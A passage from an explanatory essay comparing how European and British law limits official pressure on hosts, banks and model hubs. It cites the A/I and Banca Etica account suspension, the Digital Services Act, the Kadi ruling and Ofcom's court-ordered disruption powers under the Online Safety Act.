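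The European Digital Rights network called the case a dangerous precedent for non-commercial hosts and domain registrars. Its concern applies to any system that relies on frightened suppliers. Banca Etica would have reacted the same way whatever the evidence against A/I, because it was responding to the list. Anne Roth, a policy adviser in the German parliament who had kept a blog on A/I's platform since 2007, objected that no court had been involved.

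### European and British law

European and British law relies more on rules about how officials may give orders than on a ban on coercion. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a government may restrict expression only if the restriction has a legal basis, pursues a legitimate aim and is proportionate. An official who pressured a model hub without legal authority would struggle to show a legal basis, but the developer would still have to prove that the official was responsible for the restriction.

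The EU's Digital Services Act protects hosts from liability for illegal content they don't know about, as long as they act quickly once they find out. Official orders to remove content must cite a law and give reasons, and hosts must usually tell users why they removed something. If a hub removes a model, a developer in Lyon should therefore get an explanation, but a developer in Ohio may not.

People sanctioned by the EU can ask its courts to remove them from the list. In Kadi (2008), the EU's highest court struck down the freezing of a Saudi businessman's assets because he had never had a proper chance to answer the accusations, even though the UN Security Council had put him on its own sanctions list. That right doesn't help Europeans sanctioned only by the United States. A 1996 EU regulation forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions, but the EU wrote it for measures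 against countries such as Cuba and Iran, and it didn't stop Banca Etica from suspending A/I's account.

Britain has the most explicit power over enablers. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop serving a site that breaks the Act, or to order internet providers and app stores to block access to it. Ofcom normally has to convince a judge first, which protects lawful sites better than a phone call from an official or a listing by the Treasury would. The delay also gives a site's operator time to find other suppliers.
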